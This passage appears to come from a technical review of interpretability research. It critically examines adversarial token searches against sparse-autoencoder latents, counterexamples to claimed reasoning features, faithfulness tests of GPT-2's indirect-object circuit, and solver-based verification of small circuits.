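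Each group has two guaranteed slots for its best prompts, and all groups compete for the rest. There are 4 of these free slots before a gradient step and 14 before a prediction step, because a prediction step takes less computation. They go to the children that improve most on their own group's previous best. Suppose the best activation is 30 in one group and 12 in another. A child that reaches 17 in the weaker group gets priority over one that reaches 31 in the stronger group, because it improved by 5 rather than 1. EPO's selection would have removed the weaker group, even though it was improving faster. No group can take more than twice its proportional share of the free slots, so with three groups the limit is two thirds.

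Cardoso and colleagues compared four methods on 486 latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. *ADAPT* reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of the latents, EPO on 78.6%, and beam search on 84.0%. This is good evidence for combining groups with better starting prompts, but it doesn't show how much each contributes to the advantage.

### Why two comparisons disagree

The same tests in *ADAPT* produced a surprising result about the older methods. GCG beat EPO on 63.2% of the latents. In ContextBench, EPO had beaten GCG on 92.4%. Both results are for SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B and concern the highest activation reached, but the conditions differed:

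| | ContextBench | *ADAPT* |
|---|---|---|
| Latents studied | 102 | 486 |
| Text that counts | Cross-entropy of 3 to 9 | Any |
| Prompt length | 36 tokens | 10 for GCG, 8 to 15 for EPO |
| Steps | 150 | 50 |
| EPO | Population of 8 | Population of 6 |
| GCG | Population of 1 | Best of 6 independent prompts |
| Latents on which EPO wins | 92.4% | 36.8% |

The fluency filter explains part of the reversal. EPO aims for fluent text and GCG doesn't, so 754 of EPO's 838 outputs in ContextBench fell within the permitted range, compared with 124 of GCG's 306. GCG produced text in that range for just 80 of the latents, so it would have had no usable inputs for about a fifth of them when testing a claim limited to that range. The 92.4% appears to leave out those latents, which makes GCG look better than it was.

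But the filter is probably not the whole explanation. When Graham and colleagues counted all outputs regardless of fluency, EPO's activations still averaged 3.3 times that of the strongest example from a text corpus, and GCG's averaged 2.2 times. This comparison is only suggestive because it uses averages over many outputs rather than each method's best, but it shows no sign of the advantage GCG had in *ADAPT*.

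The rest of the explanation is probably how each study divided its computation. In ContextBench, GCG developed one prompt at a time while EPO developed eight, so EPO tested eight times as many texts if every prompt had the same number of children. In *ADAPT*, each method worked on six prompts. GCG's six were independent, and only the best one counted. EPO's six formed one population, each with a different fluency weight, from 0.1 to 15. Cardoso and colleagues point out that such a population quickly fills with minor variations of one prompt. It then resembles a single GCG run that uses extra computation on fluent versions, which earned no credit in their comparison.

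Independent attempts are valuable when individual runs often fail. If each run has a 30% chance of finding a strong prompt, the chance that at least one of six independent runs finds one is $1 - 0.7^6$, or 88%. If all six slots hold versions of the same prompt, the chance is closer to 30%.

Small rule changes can also reverse the ranking within one benchmark. When Graham and colleagues optimized and scored the average activation over all tokens instead of the highest, GCG beat EPO on 68.4% of latents, even with the fluency filter. Repetition may be the reason, since repeating a triggering word keeps the average activation high and lowers the cross-entropy. The filter can also change which assistant looks better in EPO-Assist. Prompts made with the smaller GPT-4o-mini had less effect on the model's predictions overall than those made with GPT-4o. But more of them met the fluency limit, and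 among texts that met it, GPT-4o-mini's version won 60% of the time.

The choice of search should therefore depend on which inputs the claim covers. If the claim covers only ordinary text, EPO is a reasonable choice, preferably with several independent populations instead of one large one. If the claim covers every string of tokens, the fluency weights waste computation, and *ADAPT* or several independent runs of GCG make more sense.

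Asking a language model for candidates is also worth trying. In ContextBench, EPO reached a higher activation than GPT-4o's texts on 97.3% of latents, but in the stories GPT-4o beat EPO 87.5% of the time within the fluency range. GPT-4o had the advantage of being given the word the model was supposed to predict, but anyone testing a claim about a model's answers has that information too.

A second kind of search helps because different methods fail on different latents. In *ADAPT*, GCG did better than beam search in the early layers of Gemma 2 2B and slightly worse in the last layers. If GCG finds no false positive for a latent in the last layers, beam search is a better next step than another run of GCG.

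## Searches against claimed features

When a latent labelled "ships" activates on a text about zeppelins, the label has failed on that text, but the fault could lie in three places. The model may confuse zeppelins with ships. The model may keep them apart while the SAE's dictionary (its set of latents) mixes them up. Or the model and the dictionary may both work well, but the latent stands for large passenger craft and the label is badly worded.

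A probe, which is a classifier trained on the model's activations, can help show whether the fault is in the model, the dictionary or the label. If a probe for ships also responds to the zeppelin text, the fault is probably in the model. If the probe classifies the text correctly, the fault is in the dictionary or the label, and the next step is to check whether the latent's errors follow a rule. If they do, as when the latent is also active on airliners and trams, it needs a better label. If they don't, as when a stray comma in a recipe activates it, no short label will fit and the fault is in the dictionary.

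### Changing one token

Li and colleagues tested dictionaries as a whole. Texts with similar meanings should have similar active latents, and texts with different meanings should not. To find exceptions, they used a version of GCG that changes a single token, with four goals:

| | All active latents | One latent |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Reduce the overlap with the original text's latents | Switch on a latent with one of the lowest values on the original, or switch off one with the highest |
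| Targeted | Increase the overlap with an unrelated text's latents | Switch on a latent that is active only on the unrelated text, or switch off one that is active only on the original |

The researchers used five combinations of model and SAE, based on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. The texts came in pairs, such as a business headline and a sports headline, or a harmful request and a harmless question. Each test used 200 pairs whose latents overlapped by less than 30%, or 35% for the smallest model. They added "The previous sentence is about" after every text and read the latents at the end of that phrase. The results therefore concern how the model sums up a sentence, and a latent counted as inactive may still have been active on a word inside the sentence.

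On harmful requests, with the largest SAE for Gemma 2 9B, the targeted search nearly doubled the overlap with the unrelated text. The untargeted search reduced the overlap with the original to between 20% and 30%. Searches aimed at single latents succeeded for over 60% of the latents selected, and for about 90% when the goal was to switch a latent off. The trends were the same for the other models and texts.

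In one example, the search replaced "sales" with "defenses" in the headline "Federated sales decline in August". This raised the overlap with a headline about the runner Hicham El Guerrouj from 27.1% to 61.3%. In another, it replaced "Depot" in "Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views" with "UITableView", a name from Apple's programming tools, and only 23.8% of the original latents remained among the most active. The unrelated pairs had been chosen for overlaps below 30%, so by this measure changing one word made the headline as different from its original as an unrelated sentence.

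The search consistently failed at one task, activating the latents with the lowest values. Li and colleagues think most of these are dead latents, which no text can activate. That is plausible, but the search may have missed inputs that work, because each attempt tested at most 1,000 replacements at one position, out of Gemma 2's roughly 256,000 tokens. Running a large corpus through the model would help decide between the two explanations, because a latent that is active anywhere in the corpus isn't dead.

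### Is one token a small change?

These results count against the dictionary only if the edits barely changed what the texts meant. To support this, Li and colleagues assume that the change in meaning is between $L_1$ and $L_2$ times the number of edited tokens. But one-token edits can change meaning by very different amounts. Inserting "not" into "The captain is sober" reverses its meaning, while replacing "captain" with "skipper" changes almost nothing.

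Suppose the first edit changes the meaning by 10 units and the second by 0.1. Both fit the assumption if $L_1 = 0.1$ and $L_2 = 10$, but then any one-token edit may change the meaning by anything from 0.1 to 10. Because there are only finitely many texts up to a given length, suitable constants always exist as long as no two different texts mean exactly the same. The paper doesn't give values for $L_1$ and $L_2$, so the assumption is almost no help in judging whether a particular edit was small.

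The search can't insert a word in the middle of a text, but it can replace one, turning "a truly good film" into "a not good film". A latent for praise should switch off after that edit. Results from the researchers' probes hint that such reversals happened occasionally. After the edits, the probes missed positive sentiment in film reviews 1.5 to 4.5 percentage points more often, depending on the model. In each model, this was the largest increase among the four kinds of text, and one word can reverse sentiment more easily than it can the other properties. But the increases are far too small for reversals to explain most of the successes.

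Changes of subject are harder to dismiss. "Federated defenses decline in August" no longer reads like news about a retailer and could well be about sport, so some of its new overlap with a sports headline may be correct.

A separate test with synonyms largely avoids this problem. Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write 50 versions of each text with one word replaced by a synonym. On average, the overlap between the most active latents for the original and for the new version fell to between 66.2% and 73.4%, depending on the SAE. The meaning hardly changed, and nobody had searched for replacements that would lower the overlap. This is better evidence that the full set of active latents is fragile than the more dramatic results with "UITableView".

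In the same test, none of the synonyms switched any of the selected latents on or off in any of the five SAEs. The selected latents had the highest and lowest values, so the ones that did switch were presumably in between. A label for a strongly active latent can therefore still apply after ordinary rewording, even when the set of active latents changes.

### Did the model move or only the dictionary?

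Li and colleagues argue that their edits leave the model's own activations mostly intact, which would mean the fault lies in the SAE. Their main evidence is that the probes still recognized the broad subject or sentiment of the edited texts. They also had the model complete "The previous sentence is about", and its summaries rarely mentioned the inserted token.

However, a probe measures only one property. It computes a score $w^\top h + c$ from the activations $h$, so an edit that changes the activations by $\Delta$ changes the score by $w^\top \Delta$. For example, suppose $h = (3, 0)$ and the probe uses only the first number, so $w = (1, 0)$. An edit with $\Delta = (0, 5)$ leaves the score unchanged, although it moves the activations by more than their original length. A latent that measures the second number would correctly rise from 0 to 5.

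Comparing one yes-or-no property with a whole set of latents makes the model look steadier than it may be. A fairer comparison would train the same kind of probe on the latents. If that probe still classified the edited headline as business, the dictionary would have kept the information too. Measuring the size of $\Delta$ directly would also help.

Two of the paper's other results suggest that the model's activations did change. The untargeted search worked better in deeper layers, and Li and colleagues attribute this to small input changes that can cause disproportionate changes in the activations, which is hard to reconcile with activations that stay mostly intact. Texts optimized against one model also disrupted the latents of other models, though less strongly, which a quirk of one SAE can't explain. Either SAEs share a weakness, or each model's activations changed because the text now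 contained a strange word.

The results are a good reason not to treat the full set of active latents as a stable summary of a text, but they don't show how much of the instability comes from the dictionary. Li and colleagues suggest using such attacks to filter out unreliable latents, and don't think the results discredit SAEs.

They also attacked two latents with clear interpretations on Neuronpedia, a website that lists latents with labels. One, in layer 29 of Gemma 2 9B, activates on words such as "hurled", "fled" and "fell". The passage that activates it most is about a man named Washington who is stabbed several times and hurls a radio against a post. Changing "several" to "Mesozoic" stopped the latent from activating on "hurled". This looks like a false negative, because the verb is still there.

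But the latent had also been active at "radio" and "post", and the researchers needed a different edit for each of those words. Under the definition used earlier, a text is a false negative only if the latent is inactive throughout, and none of the three edits is shown to have produced such a text. "Stabbed Mesozoic times" is also hardly ordinary English. The example does show that the latent depends on the surrounding words as well as the verb, and a label listing only verbs would omit that dependence.

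### Latents for reasoning

Ma and colleagues tested the more specific claim that some latents are features of reasoning itself. Several earlier papers had interpreted latents this way because the latents were more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. Such latents could instead be detecting the phrases people use when they reason, such as "wait" or "let us consider".

The researchers selected candidate latents using Cohen's $d$, the difference between a latent's average activations on two kinds of text, divided by the standard deviation. They compared web text with two collections of reasoning, one of difficult mathematics problems and one of general questions. In nearly every configuration, they kept the 100 latents with the largest differences. The 22 configurations included 14 main ones, 6 with additional models, and 2 with other ways of ranking the latents.

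The first test inserted a few of each latent's most activating tokens into ordinary text. For each latent, the researchers compared 500 unaltered texts with 500 altered ones, tried eight ways of inserting the tokens, and kept the result from the one with the largest effect. Insertion raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the candidates in the main configurations, and 43% to 96% across all 22 configurations.

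These figures include effects as small as $d = 0.2$. At that size, if activations were normally distributed, an average altered text would score higher than only 58% of the unaltered ones. Choosing the best of eight methods doesn't inflate the figures much, because with 500 texts in each group, $d$ would rarely reach 0.2 by chance. Raising the threshold to 0.8 lowers the share of candidates to between 23% and 66% in the main configurations, and to between 1% and 8% in the two Gemma 2 models.

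A higher average also isn't the same as a false positive. The researchers give absolute activations for one configuration, layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B with the mathematics problems:

| Text | Mean activation | Median activation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 416.5 | 26.2 |
| Ordinary with inserted tokens | 549.8 | 68.5 |
| Reasoning | 558.3 | 144.2 |

The inserted tokens had almost the same mean effect as real reasoning but less than half the median effect, so a few very high values probably account for the apparent match. In the first row, the average on ordinary text was already 75% of the average on reasoning, so these latents were not very selective to begin with. That is a weakness in how researchers choose such features, and finding it doesn't require a search.

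### Counterexamples written by a language model

Inserted tokens had little effect on the remaining candidates, so Ma and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to search for counterexamples. They gave it a latent's top tokens and passages and asked it to guess what the latent detects. In each round, Gemini wrote five texts without reasoning that should activate the latent, and five paraphrases of reasoning that should not. The search stopped after ten rounds, or earlier if three texts without reasoning had activated the latent above 50% of its highest activation (false positives) and three paraphrases had stayed below 5% (false negatives).

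The researchers tested up to 20 latents per configuration, for a total of 248 in the main configurations and 374 overall. These totals count a latent once for each configuration in which it appeared. The researchers classified none of the latents as a genuine reasoning feature.

One of these latents, in Gemma 3 4B, was active on the "I" in "First, I need to". It was also active on a passage in which the narrator needs to catch their breath after running from the subway, and on another about finding a suitcase at the airport. It was inactive on paraphrases that discussed how to improve search queries but didn't use "I". These examples refute the label "reasoning" for this latent and suggest a better one, because the errors follow a simple rule about wording.

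### Does the definition decide the result?

Ma and colleagues call a latent a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three conditions. It must be reliably active on reasoning and much less active on other text. Phrases typical of reasoning must not activate it by themselves. It must also remain stable when someone rewrites the reasoning in a different style.

Three successes in up to 50 attempts at each kind of counterexample are enough to fail a latent, so one that handles 94% of these texts correctly could still fail. In practice, the failures were more common than that. The researchers report the number of rounds for 153 latents, and about three quarters needed only one or two. After two rounds, Gemini had written ten candidates of each kind, so at least three in ten had worked. Gemini was deliberately looking for weak points, so this isn't an error rate for everyday text, but the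 result doesn't depend on a few rare exceptions.

A bigger problem is that the researchers told Gemini to preserve the content and reasoning in its paraphrases but describe no separate check that it did. Some of the published paraphrases are convincing, such as one that keeps the calculation of how long four erasers last at one a day but words it differently. Others drop the reasoning. In one original passage, a writer considers which areas of AI research are the most active, while a paraphrase listed for the same latent just says that generative AI is advancing rapidly. A latent for reasoning should not activate if the paraphrase no longer contains reasoning.

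Some of the supposed false positives arguably contain a little reasoning. One begins "First, I need to determine if the car tires are properly inflated", and its narrator then looks up the recommended pressure and tries to work out which tyre is low. Gemini proposed the explanations, wrote the texts and made the final classification, so if it misjudged what counts as reasoning, the error affected every stage. The clear cases, such as the narrator out of breath, are enough to refute many of the labels, but the finding that none of the 248 features was genuine deserves more caution.

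The study applies the procedure only to candidate reasoning latents. It would also help to run it on latents with uncontroversial labels, such as one for French text. If it rejected those too, its rejection of the reasoning latents would be weak evidence against them.

Ma and colleagues reply that the definition is strict on purpose. A latent that detects "wait" can separate reasoning from other text very well, and amplifying it makes the model write "wait" more often, which may change how the model continues. Neither effect shows that the latent represents reasoning. The researchers also limit their conclusion to single latents selected by comparing two kinds of text. Reasoning might be spread over many latents, or one latent might combine a phrase with some aspect of reasoning.

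The reply is fair, because the earlier papers did describe these latents as features of reasoning. Most of the counterexamples would not have contradicted a narrower label, such as "phrases common in written reasoning". If that is what researchers have found, they should use that label.

### Could sparsity hide reasoning?

The counterexamples show that the labels were wrong, but they don't explain why no latent for reasoning turned up. Ma and colleagues offer a theory that blames the dictionary. In their simplified model, a passage of reasoning produces activations

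$$h = a v_1 + b g$$

where $v_1$ is a fixed direction for a recurring phrase such as "wait". The rest, $g$, is random variation spread evenly over $m$ other directions. It stands for the many ways of phrasing and arranging the same reasoning. An SAE has to rebuild $h$ from a few active latents, so its training objective includes a penalty, with weight $\lambda$, for every unit of activation. In this model, the penalty reduces each component by $\lambda/2$ and sets anything smaller than that to zero.

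The phrase survives because all of its strength is in one direction. With $a = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the SAE keeps 0.75 of it. The variation is divided among many directions, so each part may be too small to keep. The expected share of its energy that survives is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\; \frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad \text{where } u = \frac{\lambda \sqrt{m}}{2b}$$

With $b = 1$ and 16 directions, $u$ is 1 and the limit is 48%. With 144 directions, $u$ is 3 and the limit is 0.3%. The total amount of variation is the same in both cases, but almost all of it disappears in the second.

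This explains how an SAE could keep "wait" and lose the reasoning. But the result depends on the model's assumption that the phrase has a stable direction and the reasoning has none. If all passages of reasoning also shared a direction, with the same strength as the phrase, the SAE would keep 0.75 of that too. Ma and colleagues present the theory as motivation for their experiments, not as proof.

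The experiments don't settle the question either, because they compare latents with text and never test what the model's activations contain. They lack a probe for reasoning, trained on the activations and tested on the same counterexamples. If the probe classified them correctly where the latents failed, the dictionary would be at fault. If it made the same mistakes, the model might have no simple signal for reasoning that an SAE could find.

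### Labels that need adjusting

Some hits show that a feature's description needs improving but is still useful. One example is the neuron in Pythia-12B that responds to "for example". There is no dictionary between the model and a neuron's label, so only the label or the model can be wrong. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on this neuron and found that, besides "exmaple", it responds to "eg", the Spanish "ejemplo" and "Exsample".

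The misspelling "exmaple" refutes the label if the label means that the neuron detects the exact string "for example", but supports it if the label means that the neuron detects the introduction of an example, because a reader would understand the misspelled word in the same way. The Spanish word also supports the broader label.

The search also showed that the label "active on examples" needs a threshold. Almost all prompts with an activation above 5 contained a phrase related to examples, but many unrelated prompts reached activations of up to 5. The label is therefore false if any activation counts, but much more accurate if only activations above 5 do. The evidence about misspellings is weaker when the text has to be natural. A prompt ending in "Exsample" had a cross-entropy of 3.89, typical of real text, but its activation was 5.04, barely above the threshold. "For exampl," reached 8.06,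 but in a less natural prompt, with a cross-entropy of 6.85.

Thompson and colleagues suggest that the neuron responds to several phrases and adds up the evidence, since prompts such as "for EX'd example" activate it strongly. This is plausible, but the prompts also differ in their other words. One containing "ie example" reached an activation of 6.71, less than the 7.34 of a prompt ending in a plain "so for example". A proper test would keep the rest of the text fixed and add one phrase at a time.

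Graham and colleagues describe a similar refinement for an SAE latent. The corpus passages that activated it most were mainly about recent celebrities, but EPO found texts about famous people from the past that activated it even more. A label that mentioned only recent celebrities would therefore be too narrow.

In another of their examples, the published Neuronpedia label was misleading. The researchers gave GPT-4o the label and the passages that most activated the latent, and asked it for a text that would activate the latent strongly, but it failed to produce one. Running EPO, which uses neither the label nor the passages, showed that the latent responds mostly to the number "1". This refutes the label but does not count against the dictionary, because a latent for the number "1" is easy to describe.

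These two latents were chosen as illustrations from a benchmark of 205, so they aren't evidence of how common bad labels are. GPT-4o's texts did generally activate latents weakly, with the fluent ones averaging 45% of the highest activation in the corpus passages. But a text can fit a correct label without being the strongest trigger, so a weak response doesn't always mean the label is wrong. A text that clearly fits the label but produces no activation is much better evidence of a wrong label. Asking a language model for a few texts that clearly fit the label takes far less computation than running EPO, so it makes sense to try that first.

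## Searches against claimed circuits

One of the most studied language-model circuits is in GPT-2 small and completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the indirect object, "Mary". Wang and colleagues called this task indirect object identification (IOI). Across 100,000 sentences generated from 15 templates, GPT-2 small gave the recipient's name a higher logit than the giver's 99.3% of the time, and the difference averaged 3.56 over all the sentences.

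### The gift circuit and its hand-made inputs

According to Wang and colleagues, the model finds all the names, discards any that occur twice and outputs the one that is left. Their circuit does this with 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. The main steps are:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads look back to the first "John" and pass on the position of the repeated name.
2. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads use this signal to turn later heads away from "John". The S stands for the subject, who is the giver.
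3. Name mover heads attend to "Mary" instead and copy it to the output.

Some of the other heads detect the repetition in a second way, and a few lower the score of the right name. Another eight are backup heads, which took over when the researchers knocked out all the name movers at once, and the recipient's lead fell by only 5%.

To test the circuit, they replaced the output of every other head with its average over similar sentences about three unrelated people. The circuit kept 87% of the lead. They then removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model, which should affect both equally if the circuit is missing nothing. The effects matched when they chose heads at random or removed a whole class. But a greedy search for the most damaging heads found sets whose removal left the circuit and the model up to 3.09 logits apart, nearly as much as the original lead. That search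 covered components instead of texts, but it found gaps that random choices had missed.

The researchers also used their account to write sentences that should confuse the model. They repeated the recipient's name by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away. The average lead fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the error rate rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. In the control, where the extra sentence was about John, the error rate was 0.4%.

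This success supports the account because, without the account, one would probably expect another mention of Mary to make "Mary" more likely. The control shows that an extra sentence doesn't by itself confuse the model. However, any mechanism that avoids repeated names would fail in the same way, so the result is evidence that the model avoids repeated names, but not that these particular heads are responsible. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit. Taken literally, their algorithm leaves no name to output when both names occur twice, yet GPT-2 small still chose correctly more than three quarters of the time.

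### A million sampled pairs

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for ordinary task sentences on which a circuit fails. They tested the gift circuit, the circuit for completing a span of years, and one from a four-layer model that reads Python code. That model is given a function's parameter list and the start of its documentation, and must predict the next parameter to be described.

For each circuit, they measured the KL divergence on a million pairs, pairing each of 1,000 inputs with each of 1,000 replacement texts. They also ran a milder test, in which each replacement text differed from its input only in the names, the parameters or the last two digits of the year.

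| Circuit | Mean, any pair | Highest, any pair | Mean, matched pairs | Highest, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Python parameters | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Span of years | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

If the model were certain of its answer, a divergence of 5.15 would mean the circuit gave that answer a probability of 0.6%. At 14.64, the probability would be about one in 2.3 million.

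The search sampled texts at random within templates rather than optimizing tokens, so one text's score had no influence on which text came next. The true maximum score could be higher, even within the templates. The researchers also suspect that the gift circuit would do badly with objects that weren't on their list, and ask what would happen if Mary had secret plans to give someone an atomic bomb.

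The worst pairs suggested what each circuit might be missing. For the Python circuit, seven of the ten worst pairs had the same replacement text, whose parameters included "file". One input was a function with the parameters "token", "field", "request", "content", "order" and "new", whose documentation had already covered "request" and "content". The model correctly continued with "order", but the circuit's top prediction was "file", which didn't occur in the input. Since replacing the output of components outside the circuit was enough to introduce a wrong parameter name, some of those components must carry information about parameter names.

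For the gift circuit, six of the ten worst pairs involved a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit may become active only in romantic contexts. They found some support for this when they grouped all million pairs by object. The worst pairs for kisses and necklaces were especially bad, though some other objects did badly too.

The ten pairs are weak evidence for the romantic explanation. They contain only six different inputs, three of which involve a basketball, and a single sentence about a kiss accounts for four of the pairs. Gender is a more regular pattern. In all ten pairs, a man gives something to a woman, and the replacement text contains only names usually given to men. The missing components might therefore track gender instead of romance. Varying the object and the gender of the names independently could separate the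 two explanations.

### Whether the replacement texts cause the failures

Any replacement text could be paired with any input, so some of these failures may be weak evidence about the circuit. The table shows that the gift circuit's mean divergence is 89% lower with matched pairs than in the mixed test. In the mixed test, three quarters of the circuit's pairs had a divergence above 4.01. Most pairs failed, so the test could hardly identify unusual inputs.

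In the published figures for the mixed test, one of the ten worst pairs for the gift circuit has a divergence of 13.35, although the model and the circuit both rank "Erica" first. The model gives "Erica" more than 100 times the probability of any other word. Because the circuit ranks "Erica" first among 50,257 tokens, it must give it a probability of at least 1/50,257. If the model gave "Erica" a probability of 1, the divergence could therefore be at most $\ln 50{,}257$, or about 10.8. The small probability the model gives to other tokens is very unlikely to account for the difference, so either the divergence or the list of answers is probably wrong.

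The failures on matched pairs are more convincing. In one input, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house, and Jacob then gives a necklace to someone. The replacement text kept the house and the necklace but named Jacob, Kelly and Adam. The model chose "Stephen", and the circuit chose "Jacob" by a wide margin. In all ten of the worst matched pairs on the published list, the circuit chose the giver as the recipient. In seven of them, unlike in this example, the giver's name doesn't occur in the replacement text, so the circuit can't have taken it from there. The circuit is supposed to avoid the repeated name, so a lost detail about the place or object can't explain these failures. Their divergences, from 5.60 to 7.07, are also consistent with the listed answers, although the summary gives a higher maximum of 8.83.

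Seven of these ten inputs involve a kiss or a necklace, which supports the romantic explanation better than the mixed list does. But the giver is called Rachel in four of them, so the circuit may also depend on particular names.

These results don't contradict everything Wang and colleagues claimed. They measured the average lead of one name over the other, and an average of 87% is compatible with individual failures. They also removed only attention heads, whereas uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso ran a stricter test by cutting every connection outside the circuit, including those to and from the MLPs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that a circuit can look better than it is when its components can use connections that its discoverers didn't identify. The matched failures do rule out the stronger claim that this set of connections reproduces the model's choice on every sentence from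 the template.

### Changing the prompt format

Wang and colleagues tested their hand-made sentences only on the full model. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the circuit on similar prompts. One format adds "Mary was happy" before the gift, so the recipient's name appears twice. Another adds a further sentence that puts Mary on a bench, so her name appears three times. The researchers used 200 prompts of each kind and measured how much the output favored the recipient's name over the giver's.

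| Mentions of the recipient | Lead in the model | Lead in the circuit | Circuit's lead divided by model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The three-step algorithm should fail on the last two formats because both names are repeated, but the full model still favoured the recipient. Nainani and colleagues report a figure of about 89% for prompts with two mentions. This matches the average lead converted into a probability, $1/(1 + e^{-2.118})$, so it isn't directly comparable with the 23.4% of prompts on which Wang and colleagues counted errors.

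More surprisingly, the circuit did better than the model it was supposed to explain, because of how researchers isolate a circuit. In the original sentences, only the giver's name is repeated, so the circuit includes connections to the duplicate token heads from the second mention of the giver, but not from a second mention of the recipient. When the researchers disable everything outside the circuit, they remove the confusing information that "Mary" is repeated as well. The heads then detect only the repeated "John", and the circuit answers correctly.

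Nainani and colleagues call this S2 Hacking, after the second mention of the subject. They traced it to particular heads. One S-inhibition head, for example, attends about equally to the second "John" and the repeated "Mary" in the full model, but more than twice as much to "John" in the circuit.

The researchers then restored the missing connections from the recipient's repeated mentions, adding 10 connections to the original 110 for two mentions and 20 for three. The circuits now had leads of 1.621 and 0.974, or 77% and 79% of the model's, so they no longer outperformed it. A separate check across the whole model found no important new heads, and all 26 original heads were still in use.

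The altered prompts show that the three-step algorithm is wrong as a general description of the task and that the list of connections was incomplete. But the claim about which heads perform the task holds up well. The algorithm also lacks a rule for choosing between two repeated names. Nainani and colleagues found a head in layer 2 that partly explains how the model chooses, because it attends most to whichever name appears first. Both the model and the expanded circuit do better when the recipient comes first.

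S2 Hacking also shows why a search shouldn't use the circuit's accuracy as its objective. The circuit is nearly perfectly accurate on these prompts, but the difference between its behavior and the model's reveals the problem.

### What a token search would need

Running GCG or EPO on that difference would be an obvious next step, but there seems to be no well-known published study that does so. The closest work may be *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which identifies the circuit for a task, then optimizes for adversarial inputs that the model itself gets wrong and uses them to find weaknesses in the circuit. An input on which the model and the circuit make the same mistake would count as a success, even though it agrees with the claimed mechanism.

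A search against the gift circuit would need an objective that ignores irrelevant differences. In eight of the ten worst mixed pairs, the circuit's first choice was "them", a possible ending that the account says nothing about. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) avoids this by limiting the comparison to a set of candidate answers and checking whether the circuit makes the same choice as the model, right or wrong. For the gift task, the candidates are the two names. Let $m_M(x)$ be the recipient's lead in the model, and $m_C(x, \tilde{x})$ its lead in the circuit with replacement text $\tilde{x}$. A suitable objective would be

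$$\max_{x \in D} \; \min\big(m_M(x),\; -m_C(x, \tilde{x})\big)$$

This score is positive only if the model prefers the recipient and the circuit prefers the giver. The sentence about Stephen's necklace scores at least 3.4, and the pair on which the model and the circuit both answered "Erica" has a negative score. One would reverse both signs to find inputs on which the circuit is right and the model is wrong.

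The two texts also have to stay aligned, because the circuit test replaces activations position by position. Each name in $\tilde{x}$ must be in the same position as the corresponding name in $x$. Substituting one token for another keeps them aligned, but a search that inserts or deletes tokens would have to make the same change in both.

The search would have to keep the sentence a proper instance of the task, with two different people and a repeated giver, but it could change the place and the object or add a sentence in between. Searching over the object alone wouldn't need a gradient, because trying every token in GPT-2's vocabulary in that position takes 50,257 runs of the model and as many of the circuit. Someone would then discard the words that don't make sense as gifts. This would answer most of the question about untested objects, except for those that take several tokens.

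The computation is manageable for larger changes too. GCG tests 256,000 texts with its original settings, and each would need one run of the model and one of the circuit. The activations for a fixed replacement text can be stored and reused. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso computed the circuit's output for a million pairs, which is about four times as many circuit runs as the GCG search would need.

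Researchers should then test any input the search finds with many other replacement texts. If the circuit fails with only one of them, as might happen with the list containing "file", the replacement may be the cause. Researchers should be careful about repairing a circuit to fit a single failure. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a very incomplete circuit can match the model on one input by coincidence, and stop matching it as more correct connections are added. A connection that removes one counterexample may therefore be the wrong one to add, so researchers should test the repaired circuit on new inputs.

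### Proof instead of search

For some circuits, a solver can replace the search. A solver is a program that either proves a precise statement for every input in the domain or returns an input that violates it. Somani (2026) used one in *Towards Verifiable Transformers* on circuits that choose between a single and a double closing quotation mark.

Somani first tried to extract circuits from a trained model of about GPT-2's size and tested them on prompts not used in the extraction. A circuit with 17 connections chose the right quotation mark on 511 of 512 new prompts. In a similar task with square and curly brackets, one circuit was right on 255 of 256. Both circuits had been exact on the data used to select them, but each got one new prompt wrong. The only bracket circuit that passed its final test contained all 144 attention heads, which makes it nearly useless as an explanation.

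The original attention heads were also too difficult to analyze exactly because they multiply activations together. Somani therefore simplified the model's activation functions, removed its normalization layers, and used a small program with a fixed rule to set which positions the important attention head attends to. Somani then adjusted only the weights that read from and write to the program's output. In the resulting circuit, the embeddings pass through one MLP and this head to reach the output.

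For a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, Somani proved that:

- the circuit always makes the same choice as a simple reference program;
- irrelevant changes to the content make no difference;
- removing any one of the three connections changes the answer on 640 prompts;
- small changes to the final activations don't change the answer.

The last of these covers infinitely many cases. If the right quotation mark $y$ leads the wrong one $t$ by $m$ logits, and $u_y$ and $u_t$ are the lists of weights that turn the final activations into their logits, the answer is safe as long as no activation changes by as much as

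$$\rho = \frac{m}{\lVert u_y - u_t \rVert_1}$$

The denominator is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists. For example, a lead of 0.3 and a total difference of 15 would give $\rho = 0.02$. The smallest $\rho$ on the 1,280 prompts was 0.01515.

The proof is very strong within these limits, but it doesn't establish how the original model closes quotations. It applies to a rebuilt model and to a list of prompts that could have been checked one by one, though the infinitely many small changes it also covers could not. Somani reports that the solver found a counterexample on a short synthetic input outside the list. The original model also had another route to the answer, which remains in the rebuilt model. With the two attention heads from the extracted circuit disabled, the original model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, so proving that the circuit can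 do the task doesn't show that the model relies on it.

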